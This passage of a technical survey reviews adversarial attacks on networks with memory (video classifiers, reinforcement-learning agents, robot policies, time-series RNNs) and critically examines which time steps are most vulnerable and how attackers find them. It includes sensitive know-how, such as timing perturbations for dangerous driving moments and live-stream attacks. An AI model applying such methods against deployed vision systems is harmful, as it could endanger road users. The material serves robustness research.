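$J$ is the network, $E_t$ is the change to frame $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the size of the change is penalized. The $\ell_{2,1}$ norm adds up the ordinary lengths of the changes to each frame. A change of length 1 in one frame has an $\ell_{2,1}$ norm of 1, and so does a change of length 0.25 in each of four frames. The plain $\ell_2$ norm over the whole video is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so penalizing it would favor spreading the change out. The $\ell_{2,1}$ penalty removes that advantage, and the search tends to concentrate the change in the few frames where it works best.

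In the clips that Wei and colleagues plotted, the change shrank almost to zero by the last frames, but the network still mislabelled those frames. To test frames with no change at all, they also ran the search with a mask that left all but the first few frames unaltered. With the first eight frames altered, the wrong labels continued through the clean frames in three of four plotted clips. In the fourth, the network labelled the last four frames correctly again.

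| Frames altered, out of 40 | Clips misclassified | Mean change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| First 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| First 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| First 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Altering only the first frame changed the label of most clips, even though the 39 frames after it were clean. But the attacks in this table are not equally strong, because the change per pixel grew almost 28-fold as the number of altered frames fell. Wei and colleagues still judged even the largest changes invisible to the eye. They always altered the first frames of the clip, so the results don't show whether frame 1 is a better target than frame 20.

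### Does a longer memory make a network easier to attack?

Wei and colleagues concluded that LSTMs and GRUs are easier to attack than plain RNNs because they remember for longer. Their evidence is a comparison of four networks. Three are recurrent, and the fourth has no memory and simply averages the features of all the frames (pooling). They altered the first 20 frames of each clip, using perturbations computed on one network and tested on all four:

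| Network tested | Fooled by plain RNN's perturbations | By LSTM's | By GRU's | By pooling's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

An attack computed on the pooling network itself fooled it 87.3% of the time, so the attack can work without memory. Altering half the frames shifts the average even in a network that has no memory. Altering only one frame would have isolated the effect of memory much better, but Wei and colleagues give single-frame results only for the recurrent design.

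The last column is the best evidence for their claim. Perturbations computed on the pooling network, which has no memory to exploit, fooled the LSTM and the GRU more often than they fooled the pooling network itself. The plain RNN, which also has a memory, was fooled slightly less often than the pooling network.

These differences may rest on very few clips. The percentages in each column are all consistent with a test set of 62 to 69 clips. If the sets were that small, the results for the plain RNN and the LSTM differ by about three clips when each faces its own attack, and by eight in the last column. The networks may also differ in accuracy and in other ways besides memory. Nobody measured how long each one remembered, and an LSTM whose forget gates are at 0.5 forgets within a few frames.

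The altered frames also always came first in the experiment. A long memory that preserves early false information would preserve early true information just as well, so the LSTM might have looked like the safer network if the attack had come in the last 20 frames. The experiment gives modest support to the narrower claim that a longer memory makes a network more vulnerable to perturbations early in a sequence, and only for one dataset of short clips.

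### One noisy frame, a hundred steps later

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, tracked the effect of a single bad frame for longer. They trained agents with various kinds of memory to play simple video games, recorded the games, added random noise to one frame and fed the altered recording back through the network. They compared the Q-values, the agent's estimates of how much future reward each action will bring, between the original and altered recordings. Since the later frames were identical in both, any later difference had to come through the memory.

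In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the noisy frame could still change the agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. The agent's memory was a linear recurrent unit, which is related to state-space models. Wang and colleagues found similar contamination in a GRU. They also shuffled the first few frames of some recordings without adding noise. The later decisions still changed, even though each frame was an ordinary image that the CNN could process normally.

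Agents can learn to rely on old frames even when those frames contain no useful information. Wang and colleagues tested this with versions of the games in which the current screen shows everything needed to choose an action. They used gradients to measure how much each past frame contributed to the final Q-values. In every game and with every kind of memory, frames from the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant influence. Corrupted early frames could therefore also affect later actions, even when the current frame is clean.

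Random noise is a weak attack, and an optimised perturbation could presumably do more damage. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues show that a bad frame can change an action 100 steps later but do not report how often this happens.

### Attacks that stop halfway

Both of these studies fixed the later frames in advance. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents in a closed loop, where an agent's actions affect the frames it sees next. All four agents belong to the Dreamer family and learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. At each step, the agent combines a recurrent hidden state with an estimate of the current situation, which it corrects using the new camera image. The four differ mainly in how training shapes their internal representations.

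Zhang and colleagues used four simulated control tasks to test the timing of attacks with five aims. The attacker had white-box access and used both FGSM and PGD. Two attacks targeted the choice of action, one by pushing it away from the normal choice and the other by making it more random. A third lowered the agent's estimate of how well things were going. The fourth pushed the memory as far as possible from its clean value, and the fifth widened the gap between what the world model predicted and what the agent inferred from the image.

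They scored each agent by the area under its return curve. The return $R(\epsilon)$ is the total reward in an episode when each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$:

$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{1}{1000\,(\epsilon_K - \epsilon_0)} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{R(\epsilon_k) + R(\epsilon_{k+1})}{2}\,(\epsilon_{k+1} - \epsilon_k)$$

The timing tests used budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. An agent with returns of 950, 800, 500 and 200 at these budgets would score 0.625, and higher scores mean a more robust agent. The score always includes the unattacked return, so this agent would still score about 0.16 if an attack reduced its other returns to zero.

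These are the scores for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents on average in the main tests:

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Mean of the five attacks | Published average, including noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.581 |
| First half | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.749 |
| Second half | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.808 |
| Every 2nd | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.771 |
| Every 4th | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.937 |
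| Every 6th | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.955 |

Each of the five attacks did more damage when applied to the first half than to the second. The gap was wider for Dreamer-InfoNCE, another agent, with published averages of 0.681 for first-half attacks and 0.792 for second-half attacks. Widely spaced attacks had little effect. Attacking every fourth frame lowered R2-Dreamer's score by only 0.02 more than adding random noise to the same frames.

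Zhang and colleagues explain both results by the agents' memory. Early errors enter the recurrent state before the agent has a stable picture of its situation, and they keep affecting its decisions after the attack stops. When attacks are widely spaced, the clean frames in between help correct the memory. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish them from several others.

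### Other reasons why early attacks might do more harm

Attacking every fourth frame instead of every second also halves the number of altered frames, so one would expect less damage even to an agent with no memory. Measured against random noise, however, the loss fell from about 0.18 to 0.02, while halving it would have left 0.09. Something seems to recover between attacks, but this could be the agent's body as well as its memory, since a balancing robot can correct one small push more easily than a rapid series of them. Attacking a quarter of the frames in one unbroken block would show how much the spacing matters.

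The attacks on the two halves cover equal numbers of frames, but the early attack has more of the episode left to affect, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An attack in the second half cannot take away reward that the agent has already earned. If reward arrives evenly and a clean episode earns 950, a late attack can at worst cut the return to 475. An early attack that permanently disables the agent can cut it almost to zero. Some of the gap between early and late attacks therefore comes from how the return is calculated.

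Damage can also persist in the physical state. A simulated walker that falls over during the attack will still be on the ground when the clean frames return, even if its memory is perfect.

Stored errors may not fully explain why early attacks are worse. If they were the main reason, one might expect the attack aimed at the memory to show the largest difference between the two halves. For R2-Dreamer, that attack showed a difference of 0.056, compared with 0.113 for the attack that made actions more random. This is weak evidence, because all five attacks pass through the recurrent state and can corrupt it.

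*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage can persist through the physical state alone. Wu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The model acts on the current images and has no recurrent memory. They added a patch covering about 5% of the picture, kept it there for two seconds after it first had a clear effect, and then removed it. The robot then continued with the same number of steps left as an unattacked robot had at that point.

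On one set of ten simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 36.2% of 69 episodes after being attacked, compared with 100% of the matching clean episodes. It succeeded in 95.7% after a patch of random pixels, and in 89.9% after Wu and colleagues added errors to its movements that were as large as those from the attack but in random directions. The attack did no irreversible damage, since no object left the workspace and every failure came from running out of steps.

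A robot without a recurrent memory can fail most of its tasks after a two-second attack, even when the later images are clean and it has a fair amount of time to recover. If a recurrent agent does badly after an early attack in a closed loop, that result alone is therefore weak evidence about its memory.

### Resetting only the memory

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of the corrupted memory from the effect of the physical state the attack leaves behind. After the attack stops, the experimenter would run the rest of the episode twice on clean frames, once with the network's memory reset and once with the corrupted memory kept. Both runs would start with the robot and its surroundings in the same state and with the same time left, so any difference would come from the memory.

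A reset also wipes out useful information, so the experiment needs an unattacked pair of runs as a control. Suppose the average returns over the rest of the episode were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Memory kept | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 900 | 850 |
| Attacked | 500 | 600 |

The attack lowers the score by 400 in total. Resetting the memory recovers 100 of this, but a reset by itself lowers the score by 50 in unattacked runs. The corrupted memory therefore accounts for about 150 of the loss and the physical state for the other 250. Without the unattacked runs for comparison, the memory's share would look like 100. The calculation assumes that a reset does the same harm with and without an attack, which may not be true if the attacked robot is in an awkward position and needs its memory more.

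A simulator allows a version of the test that avoids this assumption, because it also has the clean image at every attacked step. A copy of the network can process these clean images along with the actions the robot actually took, which produces the memory the network would have had if it had seen the clean images. Putting that memory into the attacked run removes the false information without losing anything else. *ARB4WM* includes neither version of the test.

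Both versions require restoring the simulation exactly, but Wu and colleagues found that their simulator's standard snapshot did not do this. It left out the internal command of the robot's gripper, the camera image at the moment of saving, and some settings that affect the position and appearance of fixtures. As a result, two runs from the same snapshot could differ by up to 198 of 255 brightness levels in some pixels before anyone had altered either run.

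Researchers have reset an LSTM's memory mid-task, though for a different purpose. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), an LSTM controls a robot hand and seems to learn the physical properties of the hand and cube as it works. In 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips each, the researchers reset the LSTM's hidden state after the 10th and 30th flips. By then, a flip took about four seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. Each reset made the next flips markedly slower, after which the hand sped up again. The risk of dropping the cube stayed close to zero because the cube was already in a good position.

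In other trials, the researchers kept the memory but suddenly changed the physics of the simulation. The hand was more likely to fail than after a memory reset. They suggest that the hand kept making movements suited to the old physics. A wrong memory may therefore be worse than an empty one, although the sudden change itself could have caused some of the failures.

### Noise added directly to the memory

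The reverse experiment keeps every image clean and disturbs only the hidden state. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, did this with plain RNNs, GRUs and Mamba models trained on mazes and on Procgen, a set of arcade-style games. In the mazes, the agent has to find a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can take a better route next time.

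After a few attempts the agent settles on a route, and its hidden state traces nearly the same loop every time. Li and colleagues added random noise to the hidden state at one step. In the mazes and most of the games, the hidden state left its loop but soon returned. Over 1,000 steps, small gaps between two runs shrank in trained networks and grew in networks with random weights.

In Bossfight and Bigfish, the hidden state took much longer to settle than in the other games, and in some levels it recovered only partially. Both games are full of enemies, projectiles or fish that move independently of the player. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore never sees the short, repeating pattern of images that restores its hidden state in the other games.

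This recovery can be consistent with the CartPole result, where one noisy frame could change a decision 100 steps later, because the two experiments measure different things. Li and colleagues disturbed agents that were repeating a familiar route, so each new round supplied the same information again and could overwrite the error. They also judged recovery by whether the hidden state returned to its loop. Wang and colleagues looked at individual decisions, which even a small remaining difference in the hidden state can change when two actions are nearly equal.

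Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the size of the gap can mislead. They gave maze agents a hidden state from an agent that already knew the best route, and the agents then typically settled on that route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. The benefit remained when the researchers randomised all but the few directions of the hidden state most closely tied to behaviour, but disappeared when they randomised only those few directions.

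Quick recovery from random noise therefore doesn't show that a network would recover as quickly from an attack. In a hidden state with 256 units, random noise puts on average only 1/256 of its squared size into any one direction, while an attacker can try to aim the whole disturbance at a single direction. An obvious target would be the long-lasting direction that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their sentiment networks.

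These tasks involve short clips, arcade games, simulated bodies and robot hands rather than driving, and a delay of 100 steps in CartPole cannot be converted into seconds on a road. Li and colleagues also limit their findings to tasks that restart repeatedly. A car on an ordinary journey does not return to its starting point every few seconds, and it shares the road with others who move independently. In that respect, traffic is more like the two games where the memory was slow to recover than like a fixed maze.

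## What makes a time step critical and how such steps are found

A critical time step is one at which a perturbation of fixed size does the most harm. If $L$ is the loss that measures this harm, the criticality of step $s$ is the largest increase in loss that an attacker can cause by changing that step alone:

$$C_s(\epsilon) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L(x_1, \dots, x_s + \delta, \dots, x_T) - L(x_1, \dots, x_T)$$

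Calculating this directly takes a separate attack on every step, so researchers mostly use cheaper substitutes. The substitutes often disagree about which steps matter.

### Gradients, deletion and sufficient sets

The cheapest substitute is the size of the gradient at each step:

$$G_s = \left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_s} \right\|$$

One backward pass through the unrolled network gives this value for every step, but it requires white-box access. For a very small budget, $C_s$ is approximately $\epsilon G_s$, and the approximation gets worse as the budget grows. If the budget caps the change to each pixel, the norm here is the sum of absolute values.

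Deletion needs only the model's outputs. The attacker replaces one input with a neutral value $b$, such as a blank frame, and records how much the output changes:

$$M_s = \left| \, y(x_1, \dots, x_s, \dots, x_T) - y(x_1, \dots, b, \dots, x_T) \, \right|$$

Some attacks on forecasting models use deletion scores to decide where to keep a perturbation. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes one that perturbs the whole input, scores each time step by masking it, and then restores all but the most important steps to their original values.

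The third approach looks for the smallest set of steps that is enough for a successful attack:

$$\min |S| \quad \text{such that some } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta_t\| \le \epsilon \text{ for } t \in S, \text{ and } \delta_t = 0 \text{ elsewhere, makes the output wrong}$$

This comes closest to what an attacker who can alter only a limited number of frames wants to know, but the number of possible sets grows very fast with the size of the set. There are 4,950 ways to choose two frames from a hundred, and about 75 million ways to choose five. The $\ell_{2,1}$ penalty used on the 40-frame clips is one way to approximate the answer without trying every set.

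### A four-step example

A memory that holds a single number is enough to show how far these measures can disagree. Let

$$h(t) = a(t)\,h(t-1) + x(t), \qquad h(0) = 0$$

where $a(t)$ plays the part of a forget gate. The gate is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 at steps 2, 3 and 4, and the four inputs are 5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The memory then takes the values 5, 4.6, 0.56 and 0.604, and the last of these is the output.

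A change to the input at step 1 passes through all three gates before it reaches the output, so the gradient for that step is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081. A change at step 4 passes through no gates, so the gradient there is 1. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the gradient times the input, which is 0.405 for step 1 and 0.1 for step 4.

| Step | Input | Gradient of final output | Change if input becomes 0 | Change if input becomes the average, 1.325 | Gradient of the sum of all four values of $h$ |
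|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.081 | 0.405 | 0.298 | 2.071 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.110 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.103 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.225 | 1 |

The gradient ranks step 4 first and step 1 last, while deletion ranks step 1 first. Deletion measures how much of the output came from each step, whereas critical time steps are defined by the effect of an equal change to each step, which the gradient measures. An attacker who may change one input by 0.1 can move the output by 0.1 at step 4, but only by 0.008 at step 1. Deleting step 1 has the largest effect because it changes the input by 5, fifty times as much as the other deletions do.

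The deletion ranking also depends on what replaces the deleted input. Step 4 ranks first again if the replacement is the average input instead of zero. In video, replacing a frame with a black frame, an average frame or a copy of the previous frame could produce different rankings.

The ranking depends just as much on which output is used. A steering network produces an angle at every step, so the sum of all the outputs may measure harm better than the last output alone. Ranking the steps by the gradient of that sum puts step 1 first and step 4 last, because a change at step 1 can affect all four outputs, while a change at step 4 can affect only one.

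A sliding window complicates this further, because the same frame occupies a different position in each window. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations* criticises existing attacks on forecasters for perturbing each window independently even though consecutive windows share data. In the steering network of Eraqi and colleagues, a measure of a frame's criticality should therefore include the harm to all ten or so steering decisions that use it.

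Suppose the attacker wants to push the final output above 1 and may change each input by up to 0.25. Changing a single step is not enough, since even changing step 4 raises the output only to 0.854. Changing steps 3 and 4 together raises it to 1.079, so they are the smallest sufficient set.

All these calculations hold the gates fixed, but an attack on an LSTM can change them too. If an attack at step 3 raised the gate from 0.1 to 0.9, the memory would keep most of the early 5 and the output would rise from 0.604 to 3.916. As with the closing gate earlier, an LSTM's gradient would underestimate a shift this large.

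### Why LSTM gradients point to late steps

In trained LSTMs, the gradient is often largest at the last few time steps, even when the network relies on earlier ones. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) tested this with artificial data. Each example was 100 time steps of random noise in 100 channels, with a block of useful signal at a known position. An LSTM had to sort the examples into two classes.

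When the signal lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM reached 98.6% accuracy, so it must have used that part of the sequence. But the overlap between the gradients and the signal was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the visible gradients were in the last few steps, which held only noise. (With the signal in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. It had barely learned the task, so its gradients there say little.)

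The overlap score depends on the size of the gradients as well as their position, so it could be low because the gradients were small. A second experiment avoids this problem. Ismail and colleagues trained an LSTM to tell from brain scans which task a person was performing. Each recording ended with a rest period that contained no information about the task. When the inputs were ranked by the LSTM's gradients, more than 70% of the top tenth came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs ranked highest using a modified LSTM lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

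They attribute the bias to the forget gates, which shrink the gradient at each step back in time. Their derivation overstates how fast the gradient shrinks because it multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step. A value in the cell state passes through these only when the network reads it out. The experiments do not depend on the derivation.

The bias matters less to an attacker limited to tiny changes than to someone trying to explain a decision, because a small gradient at step 40 correctly indicates that a tiny change there will have little effect. An attacker who can make larger changes is more likely to overlook useful early frames when ranking by gradient. Ismail and colleagues removed inputs rather than attacking them, so their results do not show how large the changes must be before this becomes a problem.

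The bias toward late steps is not built into the LSTM design. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the artificial tests and found the bias after ordinary training, but not after training with a method that takes the gradients into account.

Another remedy combines gradients with deletion. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), which analyses lung scans, describes temporal saliency rescaling. It masks one step at a time and adds up how much the importance scores $R$ change across the whole sequence:

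$$\Delta_s = \sum_{t,i} \left| R_{t,i}(x) - R_{t,i}(x \text{ with step } s \text{ masked}) \right|$$

Here $i$ indexes the features at each step. The method then scores the individual features in the same way and multiplies the two scores. An early step can score highly if masking it changes the gradients elsewhere, even when its own gradient is near zero. The method requires one gradient calculation per masked step, and the result still depends on the replacement value.

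### Finding key frames without access to the model

An attacker without the model's weights can still rank frames by sending it altered videos and observing its outputs. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, did this with two classifiers that returned only their top label and its probability. LRCN feeds CNN features into an LSTM, while C3D applies convolutions across space and time and has no recurrent memory. Each clip had 16 frames.

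The search starts with a successful attack that replaces the whole clip with one that has a different label, then restores the original frames one at a time. If the wrong label remains highly probable with frame $t$ restored, the attack works without changing frame $t$. The search ranks the frames this way and drops the least useful ones from the attack as long as the label stays wrong and the average change stays below a limit. Further queries then shrink the changes to the frames that are still altered.

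These are the median numbers of queries per clip for the LSTM classifier, when any wrong label counted as a success:

| Where the attack may make changes | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| All frames | 12,360 | 18,655 |
| Key frames | 14,714 | 15,370 |
| Salient regions of key frames | 8,422 | 13,312 |

Every attack in the table eventually succeeded. On UCF-101, choosing key frames alone increased the number of queries the attack needed. The number fell when the attack also changed only the most noticeable parts of the image. The search for key frames took about 12% of the queries, and almost 40% when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label.

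On the LSTM classifier, the search selected most of the clip as "key" frames. It left only 17% of frames unaltered on UCF-101 and 24% on HMDB-51, so it changed an average of 12 or 13 of the 16 frames. It needed that many partly because the size of the change was limited. In a trial on C3D without that limit, altering an average of 2.6 frames was enough to fool the model, but each altered pixel changed by about twice as much.

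Yan, Wei and Li (2020), in *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the choice of frames should depend on how the attack is going, and trained a second network to choose them. This network reads all 16 frames and assigns each a probability of being selected. Its reward rises when the attack needs smaller changes, when the chosen frames differ from one another, and when they represent the clip well, and it falls when the attack uses too many queries. The paper also tests a simpler version that learns only from how the frames look, without feedback from the attacked classifier.

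With a limit of 30,000 queries per clip, the three methods performed as follows on the LSTM classifier:

| Dataset | How the attack chose frames | Queries | Clips misclassified | Frames left unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Heuristic ranking | 9,460 | 49% | 17% |
| UCF-101 | Learned, with feedback | 6,132 | 63% | 62% |
| UCF-101 | Learned, appearance only | 4,132 | 68% | 60% |
| HMDB-51 | Heuristic ranking | 15,663 | 66% | 27% |
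| HMDB-51 | Learned, with feedback | 18,868 | 64% | 63% |
| HMDB-51 | Learned, appearance only | 10,892 | 68% | 70% |

Both learned methods altered far fewer frames than the heuristic search. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label, the heuristic search never succeeded within 60,000 queries, while the method with feedback succeeded on 41% of UCF-101 clips.

But the appearance-only version needed the fewest queries and fooled the most clips on both datasets. Yan and colleagues used attack results to set the share of frames it left alone, but the classifier had no influence on which frames the method picked. So for this LSTM, choosing useful frames did not require feedback from the attack. The best frames may have depended more on what the clip showed than on the state of the network's memory when they arrived.

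The comparison with the heuristic search is less clear because the learned methods also attack the chosen frames differently. Neither team tested its attack on randomly chosen frames, which would show how much the choice of frames contributes to the attack's success. Another useful baseline would be a fixed schedule like that of Zhang and colleagues, who attacked every $n$th frame regardless of its content.

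Ranking frames one at a time can also miss frames that matter only as a group. If a network brakes when a pedestrian appears in any of three frames, deleting one of them changes nothing, so each scores zero, but deleting all three stops the car from braking. Haghjooei and Rezghi (2025), in *TenAd*, make this general criticism of the heuristic search, which never compares whole sets of frames, and add that selecting frames uses up queries. Their attack doesn't select key frames, and it saves queries by restricting the perturbation to simple patterns across the whole clip. Other attacks extend key-frame selection. For example, AstFocus selects frames and image regions together, according to *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025).

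Attackers also target fewer steps in the hope of avoiding detection, but this can make an attack easier to detect. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested a detector for attacks on language models used in energy forecasting. The detector compares shorter samples of the same input. An attack on 40% of the time steps did almost as much damage as an attack on all of them, but the detector missed slightly fewer of the sparse attacks (1.0%) than of the full ones (1.9%). The sparse attack had to change each altered step by more, so samples that left out some of those steps differed more from the rest.

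### Attacks that go through a simpler automaton

Some attacks on RNNs that classify time series first build a simpler copy of the network. The copy is a weighted finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a table of weights for moving between them. To build it, the attacker runs the RNN on many sequences, groups similar hidden states into one state and similar inputs into one symbol, and counts how often each symbol leads from one state to another. Running the automaton then only requires multiplying a vector by one matrix $A$ per step:

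$$v_t = v_{t-1} A_{\sigma_t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the symbol for the input at step $t$ and $v_t$ holds a weight for each state.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2022) used such a copy to choose time steps in *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata*. When every entry of $v_t$ falls to zero, the sequence has gone beyond what the automaton learned from its examples. They noticed that sequences containing such steps were more often adversarial, so they placed their perturbations at those steps.

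The attack was tested on an LSTM that classified simulated vehicle trajectories as turning left, going straight or turning right. It succeeded on 20.5%, 34.4% and 53.7% of trajectories at three increasing strengths. NewtonFool, an older attack, succeeded on 11.3%, 17.7% and 25.2%.

This advantage may be smaller than it appears. In the same experiment, PGD succeeded on only 3.8% of trajectories at its highest strength, while FGSM, normally the weaker attack, succeeded on 21.7%. This suggests that the rival attacks were poorly tuned. The automaton was also less accurate than the LSTM, with 79% test accuracy against 97%. An all-zero vector shows where the automaton lacks data, which is not necessarily where the LSTM is sensitive. Ma and colleagues did not test the same perturbations at other steps, so the contribution of timing is unknown. The LSTM only labelled trajectories and did not steer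 a car.

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses an automaton to choose sequences instead of steps. It looks for a sequence that the RNN misclassifies but the automaton classifies correctly. Such a sequence resembles others of its true class. The attack then takes the nearest correctly classified sequence of the same class and moves it towards the misclassified one until the RNN's label is about to change. Adding a little noise at randomly chosen steps then changes the label.

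On ten standard datasets, the attack in *TSFool* succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 76.8% for PGD, and its average perturbation was about a fifth as large. Part of the advantage may come from choosing easy targets, since the rival attacks had to work on the test sequences without selecting them. *TSFool* is good evidence that some sequences are much more vulnerable than others, but it does not identify critical time steps.

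### Critical time steps and dangerous moments

For an agent that chooses actions, timing can also depend on how much a decision matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind. It is the gap between the probabilities of the most and least preferred actions in state $s_t$:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a)$$

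Here $\pi(s_t, a)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$. Some agents produce Q-values instead of probabilities, and for these Lin and colleagues first convert the values with a softmax:

$$\pi(s_t, a) = \frac{e^{Q(s_t, a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t, k)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$, set to 1, controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action. The attacker perturbs the image only when $c(s_t)$ reaches a chosen threshold, and tries to make the agent take its least preferred action.

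In one game of Pong, an attack at step 84, when the ball was close to the paddle, made the agent move down instead of up and lose the point. An attack at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

This was an early demonstration that a few well-timed attacks can be enough, but it did not compare the chosen steps with a random quarter of the steps. More recent results are mixed. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the timed attack on Breakout, where one agent normally scored 356. With white-box access, the timed attack cut the score to 58, while FGSM on every step cut it to 34. When the attacker had to use a substitute model, the timed attack cut the score to 68 and FGSM on every step cut it to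 only 118. Three other agents showed the same pattern.

He and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box result to the difficulty of locating critical states. The black-box advantage probably has little to do with timing, because attacking fewer steps should not do more damage if the perturbations are the same, but Lin and colleagues had designed the timed attack around a slower and more careful method than FGSM.

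The action gap and the gradient can rank time steps in opposite orders. With two actions of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the gap is $|2p - 1|$, while the sensitivity of the probability to a small change in the agent's preference is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.98$ the gap is 0.96 and the sensitivity is about 0.02, whereas at $p = 0.5$ the gap is 0 and the sensitivity is 0.25. The gradient of the probability therefore favours moments when the agent is undecided, while the gap favours moments when it has a clear preference. Attacking at a large gap only works if the perturbation is strong enough to overcome that preference.

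What the gap detects is a dangerous moment, a point at which a wrong action leaves little room for correction. The agents in these tests received only the last four images, so the result in Pong does not depend on a long memory. (The gap is only one way to estimate the stakes. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, uses the predicted fall in Q-values over several steps.)

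In driving, critical time steps and dangerous moments can occur at different times. Suppose a car on an empty, straight road passes a speed-limit sign and its LSTM stores the limit from a single frame. That frame is critical because a small change to it could affect the car's speed for many seconds, but the danger is low because there is nothing nearby to hit and plenty of time to correct the error. If a lorry instead brakes sharply just ahead, half a second of wrong action could cause a collision. But the lorry fills the image in every frame, so perturbing any one frame by the permitted amount might barely change the output, and there may be no critical step.

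An attacker who wants a crash needs to affect the outputs during the dangerous moment, and may do so from an earlier frame. The measure of harm should then count only those outputs:

$$G_s^{\mathcal{D}} = \left\| \sum_{t \in \mathcal{D},\, t \ge s} \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial x_s} \right\|$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of steps that make up the dangerous moment. In the four-step example, suppose that the danger comes at step 4. A change at step 3 is then 90% as effective as one at step 4, but a change at step 1 is only 8% as effective, because the low gate at step 3 clears most of it. If that gate were 0.9 like the others, 73% of the effect would remain, and the attacker could alter a frame three steps before the danger began.

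## Attacking a live stream whose future is unknown

When a recurrent network is unrolled over a recorded clip, it becomes an ordinary feed-forward network with the whole clip as one large input. Papernot and colleagues used this approach to apply existing attack methods to RNNs. Running PGD on 20 frames of 64 by 64 pixels is therefore no different in principle from running it on one picture with 81,920 pixels.

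The objection is right about recordings. But a car's camera supplies a live stream, which leaves the attacker much less freedom:

| | Single image | Recorded clip | Live stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can see | The whole image | Every frame | Frames up to the present |
| What the attacker can change | The whole image | Every frame | Only the present frame |
| Time to compute | As long as it takes | As long as it takes | About one frame interval |

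In their video experiments, Wei and colleagues used all 40 frames to compute the change to frame 1. An online attacker has to choose that change before frame 2 exists.

Not knowing future frames puts an attacker at a disadvantage only if the model has memory. If a network steers from one image at a time, the best perturbation for the current frame does not depend on later frames. In a network with memory, the perturbation at step $t$ changes the hidden state, which changes how the network responds to the perturbation at step $t+1$. The perturbation that does the most harm now may therefore leave the network in a state where the next one does less. The attacker's goal can also change during the attack, for instance from steering left to steering right a second later, while an attack on a single image has only one output to change.

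### A first attempt, with speech

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, were the first to formalise the problem. In their version, the perturbation $r_t$ may depend only on inputs that arrived early enough for the attacker to process them, where $d$ is the delay:

$$r_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

An attacker who waits observes more of the stream but has less of it left to alter.

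Gong and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that recognises ten spoken commands in one-second recordings. The attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise and had to choose when. An offline search with access to the whole recording found good moments for each command. They then trained the attacker's own network, which has three LSTM layers, to predict those moments from the part of the command already spoken. At the loudest setting, the live attack changed the label of 43.5% of the recordings, compared with 90.5% for the offline search.

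Not knowing the future may explain little of this gap. The live attack's timing differed from the offline search's by 0.114 seconds on average, but the LSTM would still have been off by 0.109 seconds with the whole recording as input. Most of the timing error came from poor imitation of the search, which itself returned different results on different runs.

The speech network also produces a single output at the end, so the attacker's aim never changes, whereas a steering network produces a new angle at every frame.

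### Present and future loss

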